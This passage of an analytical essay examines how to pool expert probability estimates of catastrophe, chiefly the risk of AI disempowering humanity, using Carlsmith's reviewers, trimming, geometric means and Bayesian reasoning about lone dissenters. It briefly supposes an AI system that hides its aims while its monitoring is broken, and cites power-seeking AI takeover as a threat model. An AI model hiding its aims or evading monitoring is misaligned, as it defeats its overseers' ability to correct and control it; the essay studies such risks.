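Another confident warning about nuclear weapons proved less accurate. In December 1960 the novelist and scientific adviser C. P. Snow told the American Association for the Advancement of Science that an agreement to restrict nuclear weapons would be a risk. Without one, he said, it was certain that China and several other countries would have bombs within six years, and that some of those bombs would go off within ten years at most. He added that he was speaking as responsibly as he could.

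China tested its first bomb in 1964, well within Snow's limit. Nobody used a nuclear weapon in war in the ten years after the speech, and no stockpiled bomb exploded by accident. Writers who quote the speech as a failed prophecy tend to leave out its condition, much as people drop the condition from Marcus Williams's 70%. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons except underground, and the treaty against their spread opened for signature in 1968. Snow could have cited these treaties as evidence that the world had chosen the risk. But the arms race still sped up, so the treaties only partly excuse his forecast.

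The more serious fault is that Snow's argument doesn't support his ten-year forecast. He thought it a statistical truth that if enough countries make enough bombs, some will eventually explode, through accident, folly or madness. That is correct in the long run if the annual risk is constant, but a 5% annual risk comes to only 40% over a decade. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow would have needed an annual risk of about 37%, and he gave no reason to think it was that high. Yampolskiy's argument that no one can keep a self-modifying system free of fatal errors forever has the same gap. Even if he is right, his figure for the next hundred years depends on how often such errors occur.

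None of this shows that 1960 was a safe time. According to his adviser Theodore Sorensen, President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis between one in three and even. If Kennedy was about right, Snow's alarm was much closer to the truth than a near-zero estimate, and his only mistake was to call war a certainty. The quiet decade that followed is too little evidence to tell whether Kennedy was about right.

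### The climate survey

The last case shows where outliers can come from, though its outcome is not yet known. In 1994 the economist William Nordhaus published a survey of 19 experts on the damage from climate change. Ten were economists, four other social scientists, and five natural scientists or engineers. For a warming of 3°C by 2090, the median estimate was a loss of around 2% of world income, and the highest was around 20%. The natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times those of the mainstream economists.

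The high answers tracked professional training, whereas slips or guesses would have been scattered among the professions. Economists were thinking about an economy in which most work takes place indoors and people adapt, while natural scientists were thinking about ecosystems and an atmosphere that might not change smoothly. One natural scientist marvelled that economists could turn a single global temperature into a figure for lost income. Each group knew something that the other didn't and was answering partly outside its own field.

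Dropping the five highest of the 19 answers could have removed every natural scientist, leaving an apparent consensus that existed only among the social scientists. Nobody knows yet who was closer, because the question is about 2090. An analyst can still check whether outliers share a profession before deleting them, including for AI risk, where estimates also divide by profession.

### Forgotten false alarms

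The shuttle's engineers and Szilard show that people far from the accepted view are sometimes right. Their cases also suggest checking whether a dissenter has specific evidence or a mechanism. The engineers could point to damaged parts and a record of past failures, and Szilard to a process that Rutherford had left out, while Snow had a general argument and a date. But I could have chosen a dissenter who had an equally good mechanism and was wrong, as Szilard himself seemed to be for five years.

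## What one extreme estimate does to an average and to a range

An analyst who can't tell whether a dissenter is another Szilard or a crank still has to report a number. With a real panel's estimates, the analyst can calculate how much keeping or dropping that one person changes the result. In 2021 Joe Carlsmith of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy wrote a report on the chance that power-seeking AI causes an existential catastrophe by 2070, and put it at about 5%. Twelve reviewers, among them philosophers, forecasters and computer scientists, gave their own overall estimates. In percent, these were 0.00002, 0.001, 0.4, 0.5, 2, 2, 3.5, 9, 12, 30, 65 and 77. (The 0.001 stands for "less than 0.001" and the 77 for "more than 77".) The estimates are several years old and some reviewers have probably changed their minds, so the figures are more useful as a worked example than as evidence about the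 risk today.

The mean of the twelve estimates is 16.8%, the median is 2.75%, and the geometric mean of odds is 1.3%. To get the geometric mean of odds, one converts each probability to log-odds, averages those, and converts the result back to a probability.

| Estimates included | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All twelve | 16.8% | 2.75% | 1.3% | 0.00002% to 77% |
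| Without the lowest | 18.3% | 3.5% | 3.4% | 0.001% to 77% |
| Without the highest | 11.3% | 2% | 0.8% | 0.00002% to 65% |
| One dropped from each end | 12.4% | 2.75% | 2.2% | 0.001% to 65% |
| Two dropped from each end | 7.4% | 2.75% | 3.3% | 0.4% to 30% |

The mean depends mostly on the high estimates. The two highest, from Nate Soares and Daniel Kokotajlo, make up 71% of it. The lowest, from David Thorstad, has almost no effect, and removing it raises the mean slightly only because there is one fewer person to divide by. The geometric mean depends much more on the low estimates. Removing Thorstad's multiplies it by 2.7. If his estimate had been a million times smaller, the geometric mean would have fallen from 1.3% to 0.4%, while the mean would have stayed at 16.8%.

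Answers very close to certainty affect the geometric mean just as strongly, although this panel contains none. If Yampolskiy took Soares's place, using his estimate of 99.999999% instead of his 99% would triple the geometric mean, from 1.7% to 5.1%, while the mean would stay between 18.6% and 18.7%.

### The mean or the geometric mean

Jaime Sevilla, who researches forecasting, recommends the geometric mean of odds as the default. His main evidence is a study by Ville Satopää and colleagues, in which 1,300 people forecast 69 geopolitical questions and the geometric mean was more accurate than the mean or the median. A reader of Sevilla's post tested the three methods on about 850 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The geometric mean again did best, but the gaps were small, with Brier scores of 0.130 for the geometric mean, 0.134 for the median and 0.138 for the mean.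 Like the XPT's record, these results don't settle which method is best for a rare catastrophe.

Sevilla also argues on theoretical grounds that if everyone learns the same piece of evidence, it shouldn't matter whether they update before or after pooling their estimates. Suppose two people say 1% and 50%, and then both see evidence that triples the odds. Their new probabilities are 2.9% and 75%, with a mean of 39%. If they pool first, the mean is 25.5%, and tripling the odds raises it to 51%. The geometric mean of the odds gives 23% in either order.

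His last argument is that the mean barely changes when a well-informed insider gives a much lower estimate. If an outsider with little information says 10%, the mean is about 5% whether the insider says 0.1% or 0.01%, although 0.01% is a far stronger claim. The geometric mean of the odds falls from 1.04% to 0.33%.

The philosopher Toby Ord objected that the arithmetic mean is often the better choice when the probability feeds into a decision. In his example, one option is worth 10 for certain, and the other is a gamble that might pay 500. One expert puts the chance of winning at 10%, and a second puts it at 0.1%. The arithmetic mean, 5.05%, makes the gamble worth about 25, so one should take it. The geometric mean, about 1%, makes it worth about 5, so one should refuse. If the second expert instead says 0.0000001%, the geometric mean becomes so small that the gamble isn't worth taking even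 for a prize a thousand times larger. Ord thinks this is crazy, because an expert who might well be right still says 10%. If the second expert says exactly zero, the geometric mean is also zero, and the gamble is worth nothing however large the prize.

Ord doesn't claim that the mean is always right for decisions, and he prefers to work out the consequences under each estimate before averaging. Suppose the same two figures, 10% and 0.1%, are estimates of the annual chance that an institution fails, and what matters is how long it will last. Their mean of 5.05% implies about 20 years. But one expert expects it to last 10 years and the other expects 1,000, which averages to 505 years, so the low estimate has the larger effect on the expected lifetime.

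*Average probabilities, not log odds* adds that the mean has a practical advantage, because one unreliable person can do only limited damage to it. In a panel of twelve, one person can move the mean by at most 8.3 percentage points but can move the average log-odds without limit. The post also points out that geometric means may not add up to 100% even when each expert's probabilities do. With three experts and three rival outcomes, for example, the geometric means can come to 32.5% each, or 97.5% in total.

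A commenter there replied with a lottery example. Nine people say that a ticket has a 1 in 100 million chance of winning, and the tenth says 1 in 10. The mean is about 1 in 100, which would make lottery tickets a bargain, while the geometric mean is about 1 in 20 million. Another commenter applied the same numbers to whether someone will catch a virus containing a certain genetic sequence within a year. Nine people say 1 in 100 million based on the length of the sequence, but the tenth, who says 1 in 10, has looked it up and found it in every known variant of the Covid virus. This time even the mean is much too low. The ten estimates are the same in both cases, so nobody could choose the right method from the numbers alone.

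Sevilla and Ord ended up closer together than they began. Sevilla accepts the mean for experts who reason from mutually exclusive assumptions, but still leans towards the geometric mean for experts who have already weighed each other's arguments. Carlsmith's reviewers fit neither description well, because they had all read the same report, but Thorstad's and Soares's views of AI can't both be right. If exactly one of the twelve reviewers is right, and each has a one in twelve chance of being that one, the correct pooled probability is the mean, 16.8%. An analyst who gives Soares only a one in a hundred chance, and treats the other eleven equally, would get 12%. This seems better than giving him full weight or dropping him, though the analyst still has to justify the one in a hundred.

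### Multiplying answers step by step

An outlier can have even more influence when people estimate a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps. Carlsmith divided his argument into six, including whether the relevant kind of AI is possible by 2070, whether it is hard to align, and whether its failures grow until humanity permanently loses power. Multiplying his six probabilities gives his 5%. Thorstad gave 75%, 20%, 0.1%, 30%, 0.5% and 98%, which multiply to about 0.00002%. The result is so low mainly because of his 0.1% for the difficulty of alignment and 0.5% for disempowerment. Replacing those two with Carlsmith's 40% and 40% gives 0.7%, about 32,000 times as high.

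In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates used probabilities from 42 people in online communities interested in AI risk, who answered questions about the six steps in a version of Carlsmith's argument. Bates made 5,000 combined estimates, each time picking one respondent's answer at random for every step and multiplying the six answers. Plain multiplication gave a risk of 18.7%, but the geometric mean of the combined estimates was 1.6%, and about half of them were below 3%.

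The reason is that a low answer can't be offset by a high one. Six answers of 60% multiply to 4.7%. If one of them becomes 10% and another becomes 100%, the product falls to 1.3%, because multiplying by 100% changes nothing. Bates concluded that the risk is more likely than not below 3%.

The fall from 18.7% to 1.6% is less dramatic than it looks because it comes from switching to the geometric mean. Random mixing doesn't change the arithmetic mean, because when each step is drawn independently, the mean of the products equals the product of the means. The headline figure therefore depends on the choice of mean, which Sevilla and Ord dispute. A commenter on *Dissolving AI Risk* pointed this out and suggested the geometric mean as a good default among equally informed forecasters, with several exceptions.

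Another commenter asked what would happen without the most extreme answers, and noted that someone who gives extreme answers on three steps can affect about three times as many combined estimates as someone who gives a single extreme total. Nine of Carlsmith's reviewers gave a number for every step. Thorstad is one of the nine, or 11%, but if their answers were mixed as Bates did, 21% of the combined estimates would contain at least one of Thorstad's two very low answers. Few would be as low as his own total, because that takes both answers, but many more would be low.

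Bates dropped the top and bottom 10% of answers at each step, and the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%. Bates called this an important limitation but doubted that the trimming was justified. Without the extremes, people seemed to know nearly every step to within a factor of ten, which would be better than doctors often know the effect of a cancer drug after a clinical trial. The doubt is fair, because even if the low answers are careless, removing them also removes most of the sign that people are unsure.

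### Larger panels have wider ranges

Trimming changes the range more than it changes any average. The highest estimate from Carlsmith's reviewers is nearly four million times the lowest. Dropping one estimate from each end reduces that ratio to 65,000, and dropping two from each end reduces it to 75. There is no basis in the data for treating two as the right number to drop.

An untrimmed range also depends on how many people answered. Suppose everyone is estimating a risk of 1%, nobody has special information, and their errors are random, with a standard deviation of a factor of ten in the odds. About two-thirds of the answers then fall between 0.1% and 9%. The table shows where the extreme answers typically fall.

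| People on the panel | Lowest answer | Highest answer | Highest after dropping one from each end | Highest after dropping a tenth from each end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.03% | 26% | 9% | 9% |
| 100 | 0.003% | 76% | 59% | 15% |
| 1,000 | 0.0006% | 95% | 90% | 16% |

The risk is 1% in every row and people are equally good at estimating it. The highest answer rises from 26% to 95% only because a larger group is more likely to include someone who makes a large error, and the lowest answer falls by a factor of about 50 for the same reason. A range such as "experts say between 0.0006% and 95%" therefore depends partly on how many people were asked. Comparing the range of the 59 people at the 2026 summit with that of the 1,321 researchers in the 2023 survey would be a mistake even if both groups had answered the same question.

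Dropping the single highest and lowest estimates barely helps with a large panel. Dropping a fixed share from each end helps more, because the cutoffs stay at about the same place in the distribution however large the panel is. But dropping a tenth from each end of a panel of 1,000 means ignoring 200 people, and if a few panelists know something the others don't, they will probably be among those 200.

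An extreme answer is less surprising when the panel is larger or its members are noisier. Under the table's assumptions, a panel of twelve would have about a 7% chance of containing an answer of 77% or more, while a panel of 1,000 would almost certainly contain one. If the errors were twice as large, which is close to the actual spread among Carlsmith's reviewers, the chance for a panel of twelve would be 73%. So noise alone would often produce an estimate as extreme as Soares's, though that doesn't show that his estimate is noise.

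Real errors aren't independent either. People read the same essays and talk to each other, which narrows the range without making it more accurate.

### The optimizer's curse

The same arithmetic applies when someone compares several options and picks the one with the highest estimate. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that the chosen option will, on average, turn out worse than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. In the paper's illustration, quoted in *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates is 0.85 on average. With 30 options, it would be about two.

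Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the choice itself needn't be bad, but that believing the winning estimate is a mistake. The remedy is to treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and pull it towards what one would have expected beforehand, pulling noisier estimates more strongly. The careful economic forecaster did this by dividing the signal by four.

In *Are top existential risk estimates 50,000 times too high?* (titotal, 2026), the blogger titotal applied the idea to lists of threats to humanity using a simulation. It creates 100 threats whose true probabilities follow a power law, so low probabilities are common and high ones are rare. It then multiplies each true probability by a random error with a standard deviation of two orders of magnitude, and picks the threat with the highest estimate. In one run, that threat had an estimated 6.64% chance of wiping out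 humanity, but its true chance was 0.00002%. Over thousands of runs, the median overestimate was a factor of about 60,000.

The size of the overestimate depends on how many threats people compare and how large the errors in their estimates are. With 10 threats, the median overestimate was roughly a factor of 1,000, and each extra factor of ten in the standard deviation of the error raised it about a hundredfold. Noisier estimates also tend to rank too high. When half the threats were well understood, with errors of a factor of 10, and half were speculative, with errors of a factor of 100, the top speculative threat looked 175 times as dangerous as the top well-understood one, although it was really about a quarter as dangerous. Titotal suggests that this effect has raised AI's ranking relative to asteroids and nuclear war.

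The result depends heavily on the model's assumptions, though. One commenter objected that nearly all the true risks lie between 1 in 10 million and 1 in 100,000, while the errors cover about eight orders of magnitude, so the errors are bound to outweigh the differences in true risk. The floor of 1 in 10 million is arbitrary. Titotal chose it so that the top estimates would come out at a few percent, like published ones. With that floor and power law, the chance that even one of the 100 threats has a true probability of 1% or more is about one in a thousand. The simulation can't show whether AI is such a threat, because its assumptions practically rule out such threats before anyone makes an estimate.

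In reply, titotal reran the model with smaller errors and a wider spread of true risks, and the median overestimate was still more than a hundredfold. That is a good answer to the complaint that one odd choice of settings produced the whole effect, but the power law is still a guess. Titotal justifies it by analogy with earthquakes, wars and terrorist attacks. In each of those cases, a power law describes large and small events of one kind, but the model needs a distribution across different kinds of threat. Titotal names this as the assumption most likely to be wrong.

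How far the curse applies to someone who estimates only the risk from AI is also unclear. Titotal argues that people are asked about AI rather than supervolcanoes because somebody once ranked AI highly, and that later estimators inherited the error. Another commenter replied that several people had identified the danger independently, often before anyone ranked threats or put numbers on them, and that the model leaves out any updating on evidence. The right correction depends more on this history than on the mathematics. It should be large if AI became prominent because of a chance error in an early list, and much smaller if AI became prominent because people examined the mechanism.

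The case for correcting a panel's highest answer downward is simpler, since anyone who picks out the top of the range has selected it for being high. The lowest answer needs to be corrected upward for the same reason. Someone who quotes only LeCun's 0.01% as the sober end of the debate has chosen from many estimates, just like someone who quotes only Yampolskiy.

### When trimming is provably the best rule

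Mathematicians have found conditions under which trimming is the best possible rule. Guo and Kong (2024), in *Robust Aggregation with Adversarial Experts*, start with the example of five judges, some of whom may have taken bribes, scoring an athlete. In their model, each honest expert sees a clue about a yes-or-no question and truthfully reports what it suggests. The dishonest experts know the right answer and everyone else's reports, and can work together to mislead. The person collecting the reports knows how many experts might be dishonest, but not which ones.

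Guo and Kong look for the rule that does best in the worst case, comparing its error with that of an imaginary analyst who sees only the honest reports and knows exactly how the clues are related. If the penalty is the absolute difference between the forecast and the outcome, the best rule is to drop as many reports from each end as there may be dishonest experts, and average the rest. If six of ten experts say yes and two may be dishonest, the rule drops two yeses and two noes. Four of the remaining six say yes, so the forecast is 67%.

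The result holds only while the share of experts who are dishonest is below a limit, beyond which the best rule is to ignore everyone. If yes and no are equally likely at the start and honest experts are right 80% of the time, the limit is 37.5%. If honest experts are right 60% of the time, it is about 17%.

This result doesn't directly justify trimming p(doom) estimates. Guo and Kong consider the plain-distance penalty more suitable for decisions and the squared penalty, as in the Brier score, better for probability forecasts. Under the squared penalty, the best rule is more cautious. If two of ten experts may be lying and the honest ones are right 80% of the time, six yeses give 58%, compared with a trimmed average of 67%. Even ten yeses give only 73%, compared with a trimmed average of 100%. The analyst must also know how accurate the honest experts are and how likely a yes was to begin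 with. An analyst who knows neither can do no better than answer 50%.

The reports in the model are also only yes or no, so no one can be more extreme than anyone else on the same side. All the honest experts are equally accurate, which leaves out the case that makes discarding outliers risky, where one person knows much more than the others.

In an appendix, Guo and Kong allow experts to report probabilities and to differ in what they know, and show that a single dishonest expert can then defeat every method of pooling. Suppose one honest expert knows the answer and says either 0% or 100%, while the other honest experts know nothing and say 50%. The dishonest expert reports the opposite extreme. The analyst then sees one 0%, one 100% and the rest at 50%, whatever the truth is, and can do no better than 50%. Trimming one answer from each end also gives 50%, because it removes the only informed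 answer along with the dishonest one.

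## When a lone dissenter carries information

In Guo and Kong's last example, the expert who knows the answer and the one who is lying give reports that nobody can tell apart. An analyst therefore needs information from outside the list of estimates to decide whether to listen to a lone dissenter. Neyman (2024), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology*, illustrates Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, with a disease that affects 0.1% of people and a test that is ten times as likely to come up positive for those who have it. A positive result multiplies the odds by ten, so the patient's probability of having the disease rises from 0.1% to about 1%. To weigh an expert's alarm in the same way, the analyst needs to know how likely such an alarm would be if the danger were real, compared with how likely it would be from error alone.

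### One alarm in a panel of ten

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an analyst initially gives some danger a 2% chance of being real, and that each expert has a 1% chance of wildly overestimating it if it isn't. One of ten experts raises the alarm. If the danger isn't real, the chance of at least one false alarm among ten experts is 9.6% (1 − 0.99¹⁰). Even if a real danger were certain to set off an alarm, an alarm would be only about ten times as likely with the danger as without it, which raises the analyst's 2% to at most 18%. In a panel of 100, the chance of a false alarm is 63%, and one alarm raises the probability to at most about 3%.

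Those limits depend only on the fact that somebody raised an alarm. The analyst also knows that the others didn't, and if all ten experts saw the same evidence, more than one should probably have noticed a real danger.

| Chance that each expert would notice a real danger | Probability of danger after exactly one alarm in ten |
|---|---|
| 10% | 8% |
| 30% | 2.6% |
| 50% | 0.2% |

In the last row, the lone alarm is reassuring. A real danger would usually have alarmed about five people, so a single alarm looks like a mistake. In a panel of 100 equally perceptive experts, error alone produces one alarm on average, and exactly one alarm can't raise the probability above the original 2%.

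The silence of experts who couldn't have noticed a danger is little evidence against it. Suppose the analyst knows in advance that only one member of the panel has seen the relevant evidence, and that person raises the alarm. The chance that this expert would do so by mistake is 1%, however large the panel is, and the probability of danger can rise to 67%. But the analyst has to identify the insider beforehand. If the analyst waits for an alarm and then decides that whoever raised it must have special insight, the probability falls back to 18% or 3%.

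A second warning adds less information than it seems to if it has the same source as the first. Neyman points out that a patient who treats several related medical tests as independent will change their mind too much, because one false positive makes another more likely. Warnings from two experts are related in a similar way if both experts learned to fear AI from the same essay.

Nobody knows the false-alarm rate for p(doom), because people disagree about whether the high estimates are errors. In the 2023 survey, about one AI researcher in twenty put the risk at 70% or more. If all of those answers were errors, the false-alarm rate would be 5%, and one such answer in a panel of ten would raise a prior estimate of 2% to at most 5%.

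### What raises the weight of a dissent

The clearest reason to listen to one person over many is that the one has information the others lack. Suppose ten people forecast whether a government will adopt an unusual policy that it is planning in secret. Nine outsiders say 1%, and a senior official says 90%. The average is 9.9%, almost the same as if all ten had said 10%. Yet if the official is honest and usually well calibrated, the answer should be close to 90%. The outsiders don't contradict the official, since anyone who didn't know the plan would give an unusual policy 1%.

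In AI, private information is mostly about what the newest systems can do. People who work at AI companies see models before the public does, so a dissent from one of them about the speed of progress deserves extra weight. A dissent about whether superintelligence would kill everyone deserves less extra weight, because nobody has seen a superintelligence. Yampolskiy and LeCun both rely on public arguments, which their colleagues have had years to consider. Most of those colleagues have settled on estimates between the two men's, which counts somewhat against both.

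When a dissenter's reasons are public, other people can check them. The mathematician Timothy Gowers describes doing this in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (Gowers, 2026). He had worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and that he had thought much less about AI. He joined an advisory panel for a new institute on AI safety, read up on the subject, and found that people in the field had answered his objections long ago. He still doesn't claim to know how high the risk is. For Gowers, the dissent was a reason to look at the arguments. Once someone has examined them, the dissenter's estimate adds little, because the arguments should already include whatever made it worth hearing.

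A specific mechanism helps if it leads to predictions that others can test before the disaster. One critic of Yudkowsky's institute complained that its members claim to understand intelligence deeply enough to put the chance of doom above 99%, but make no unusual predictions about anything that happens earlier. A theory precise enough to justify 99% ought to lead to some surprising predictions about the years before. The critic added that some people at the other extreme have the same fault.

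A dissenter's record on related questions changes the estimated chance that their warning is a false alarm. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a 2022 post, collects predictions that Yudkowsky got wrong. In 1999 he guessed that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that would surpass humans, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2008 he imagined a few programmers in a basement making a breakthrough with very little computing power, whereas recent AI has needed enormous amounts of it. The post concludes that people shouldn't defer to him more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about AI risk for a long time.

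The post acknowledges that it chose bad predictions on purpose and that Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he made the first one. His full record would look better, and would include his warnings about advanced AI long before most researchers took the danger seriously. The invented example shows what a poor record would do. If the expert with special access were known to raise a false alarm one time in five instead of one time in a hundred, their alarm would raise the probability from 2% to at most 9%, instead of to 67%. That is still more than four times the starting figure. A bad record is a reason to shrink the estimate, as with the overreacting economic forecaster, and one reader of the post suggested doing this with Yudkowsky's.

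### When the answer lies outside every estimate

Two honest experts who agree can both be far from the right answer. Toby Ord gives the example of a game in which three players, A, B and C, are each dealt one card from a jack, a queen and a king, and the highest card wins. An analyst wants to know the chance that C will win, and privately asks A and B, who have each seen only their own card. Both say 50%. Either would have said 0% if they held the king, so C must have it and is certain to win. Any average of their answers is still 50%, and trimming can't help because neither answer is an outlier.

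Neyman and Roughgarden (2022) prove in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* that no method of combining forecasts can guarantee any improvement over the starting probability unless the experts' knowledge fits together in a suitable way. In their simplest counterexample, two experts each see a different coin toss, and the question is whether the two coins landed differently. Each expert always says 50%, although between them they know the answer.

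They then add a condition that they call projective substitutes, which roughly means that each further piece of evidence adds less than the one before. Two thermometers in the same room satisfy it, because the second mostly repeats the first. The coins violate it, because one toss is useless alone but both together give the answer. Risk estimates could violate it too. Suppose a disaster will happen if, and only if, an AI system is hiding its aims and its monitoring is broken, and each has an independent 10% chance. One expert learns only that the system is hiding its aims, and another learns only that the monitoring is broken. Each will put the risk at 10%, so the average is also 10%, even though the disaster is certain.

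When the condition holds, averaging is guaranteed to achieve at least some of the improvement in squared error that an ideal analyst would achieve by having all the experts' evidence and knowing how it fits together. Neyman and Roughgarden calculate how much of that improvement each method guarantees.

| Number of experts | Trusting one at random | Averaging | Averaging, then moving away from the starting probability |
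|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 71% | 76% |
| 5 | 20% | 34% | 41% |
| 7 | 14% | 25% | 31% |

The last method, extremizing, works because experts with separate evidence should be more confident together than any of them is alone. If two people start at 2% and each finds independent evidence that raises their estimate to 10%, the combined evidence supports 38%. An analyst who doesn't know the starting probability can't make this adjustment, and Neyman and Roughgarden show that no other method then does much better than averaging.

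The guarantees are weak for larger panels because one person may hold most of the knowledge. If the lone dissenter on a panel of seven experts knows the answer and the other six know nothing beyond the starting probability, averaging achieves 27% of the possible improvement, which is close to the worst the guarantee allows.

### Surprisingly popular answers

One way to find an informed minority is to ask people what they expect others to say. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses the example of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. Most people say yes, because it's a large and famous city. The minority who say no probably know that the capital is Harrisburg. Asking how confident people are doesn't help, since the two groups are about equally sure. But those who say yes expect nearly everyone to agree with them, while those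 who say no expect to be outnumbered. The average prediction is therefore too high for "yes" and too low for "no". The method picks "no" because it is more popular than people predicted.

Suppose 90% of people would say yes if Philadelphia were the capital and 60% would say yes if it weren't. People know both rates but not whether Philadelphia is the capital, so they predict that between 60% and 90% will say yes. If only 60% do, that is fewer than predicted, so the method picks no even though most people said yes. Prelec and colleagues prove that, if people reason in this idealised way, the method always picks the answer best supported by the available evidence. They also prove that no method based only on votes and confidence can guarantee this.

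They tested it on 490 items, and it made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. It did best on state capitals, cutting errors by 48%, but cut them by only 14% on general knowledge questions, perhaps because people mostly predicted a roughly even split, which gives the method little information. The other studies asked dermatologists to diagnose skin lesions, and art professionals and laypeople to price 20th-century artworks.

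The art study is the closest analogy to a rare catastrophe, because most artworks are cheap. When a work was worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of pricing it above $30,000, but the panel's majority vote did so only 10% of the time. Each professional started from the knowledge that expensive works are rare, so the vote counted that one fact repeatedly. The surprisingly popular method lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. A panel on AI risk may have the same problem if many members give low estimates because civilisation has never ended before.

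Prelec and colleagues present it as an advantage that their method accepts questions with no verifiable answer, but nobody can check whether it works on those questions. In their simulations, a study with 50 questions and 30 people would show a statistically significant advantage over majority voting only 40% of the time, and there are no resolved questions about extinction. The method also finds the answer that best fits the evidence people have, so if everyone's evidence about superintelligence is misleading, the surprisingly popular answer will be wrong too. Because the method chooses between categories, a panel could vote on whether the risk is above 1%, but even after a century of survival nobody could say whether the risk had been that high.

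Participants in the XPT predicted each other's forecasts, and strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how high others' forecasts would be. In this they seem more like the people who wrongly thought Philadelphia was the capital of Pennsylvania than the minority who knew it was Harrisburg. This is only weak evidence, because the method requires everyone's predictions, and sceptics may also have expected too much agreement with their own low estimates.

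### When the argument may be wrong

Bayes' rule also applies to estimates near zero, where the question is whether the reassuring argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a report giving a one in a billion chance of catastrophe really gives the chance if its argument is correct. The overall probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A),

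where X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound. In their example, the argument has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening if it is. The result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure.

Suppose someone argues that AI has only a 1 in 10 million chance of destroying humanity. If the argument has a 1% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 5% if it is, the overall probability is about 0.05%, or 5,000 times the original estimate. Almost all of that probability comes from the chance of a flaw, so lowering the original estimate would barely change the total. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts that Michelangelo Mangano, a particle physicist, spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰ in a talk about collider risks at Oxford. Even a one in a trillion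 chance of a mistake is 10²⁸ times larger than 10⁻⁴⁰.

A 1% chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as leading ones, and many flawed papers are not retracted. Hospital staff get doses wrong about 1–2% of the time, even though lives depend on them. A sample of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* had errors in about 11% of statistical results, largely from rounding and transcription. Even if a calculation is correct, the model may be too simple or the theory behind it may be wrong. For AI, where there is no established theory of how a superintelligence would behave, these two problems seem more worrying than arithmetic errors.

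One objection is that uncertainty could just as well lower a probability as raise it. Ord and colleagues reply that when an argument gives a figure very close to zero, almost any alternative is higher, and that the reverse is true of very high estimates. The table applies the same correction to both very low and very high estimates, keeping the risk at 5% if the argument is flawed.

| What the argument says | 1% chance of a flaw | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
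|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001% (1 in 10 million) | 0.05% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 99% | 98.1% | 89.6% | 52% | 14.4% |
| 99.999999% | 99.0% | 90.5% | 52.5% | 14.5% |

With a 1% chance of a flaw, the 99% estimate hardly moves, while the near-zero one rises by a factor of 5,000. This is because an estimate of 99% already leaves a 1% chance of being wrong, and 1 in 10 million leaves almost none. The correction doesn't favour pessimists, since the higher of Yampolskiy's published figures is just as vulnerable and loses its extra nines, falling to 99%.

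A 1% chance of a flaw is probably far too low for an argument that AI will almost certainly kill everyone, because such arguments are long and experts dispute them. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible, but argues that Yudkowsky's case for putting it above 98% does not stand up to scrutiny. If the risk without Yudkowsky's argument is 5%, someone who gives that critic an even chance of being right ends up near 52%, and a higher risk would raise that figure. Experts also dispute sceptical arguments about AI, and with the same 5% assumption, a 50% chance of a flaw raises the near-zero estimate to 2.5%.

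The correction depends heavily on the risk that remains if the argument fails. If that risk were 0.01% instead of 5%, the argument for near-zero risk, with its 1% chance of a flaw, would support an estimate of only about one in a million. Very small probabilities are often right, as they are for a particular lottery ticket, because nothing suggests a higher figure even if someone has miscalculated. For AI, the fallback estimate usually comes from what other people think.

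A person's estimate may also already include the chance of error. In *Are extreme probabilities for P(doom) epistemically justifed?*, a written dialogue, the worried participant by contrast treats very low and very high probabilities as conditional on having reasoned well, not having missed some huge factor, and not being crazy. If LeCun's "below 0.01%" already allows for all that, correcting it for error would count the same doubt twice. It would be useful to ask people who give extreme estimates whether they have included the chance that they are wrong.

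Carlsmith offers a test that people can apply to themselves. Someone who puts the risk at 1% today should see less than a 10% chance of ever raising their estimate to 10%, because otherwise their estimate should already be higher. By the same arithmetic, someone at 1 in 10 million should see at most a one in a million chance of ever reaching 10%, and someone at 99% should see at most a 10% chance of ever falling to 90%. Few people could honestly claim to be that sure of what they'd think after another ten years of AI.

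A second, independent argument for safety that also has a 1% chance of being flawed would reduce the risk from 0.05% to about 0.0005%, because both arguments would fail only once in 10,000 times. The gain disappears if the two share an assumption, for example that people will always be able to switch a system off.

### Minimal deference to pessimists and to sceptics

Daniel Kokotajlo put the risk at 65% when he reviewed Carlsmith's report, and one of his reasons was an "argument from minimal deference to pessimists". The argument is that some thoughtful people who have spent years on the subject think catastrophe is very likely, and anyone who gives their view even a little weight can't end up with a tiny estimate. If there is a 10% chance that the people who say 90% are right, the risk is at least 9%, even assuming it is zero if they are wrong.

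The argument works well against estimates very near zero. Thorstad's estimate of 0.00002% implies at most a 1 in 4.5 million chance that the pessimists who estimate 90% are right, and it's hard to see how anyone could be that sure the pessimists are wrong about a technology that doesn't exist yet. The argument is weaker against moderate estimates. Carlsmith's 5% allows for up to a 5.6% chance that the pessimists are right, and the argument doesn't show that they deserve more weight than that.

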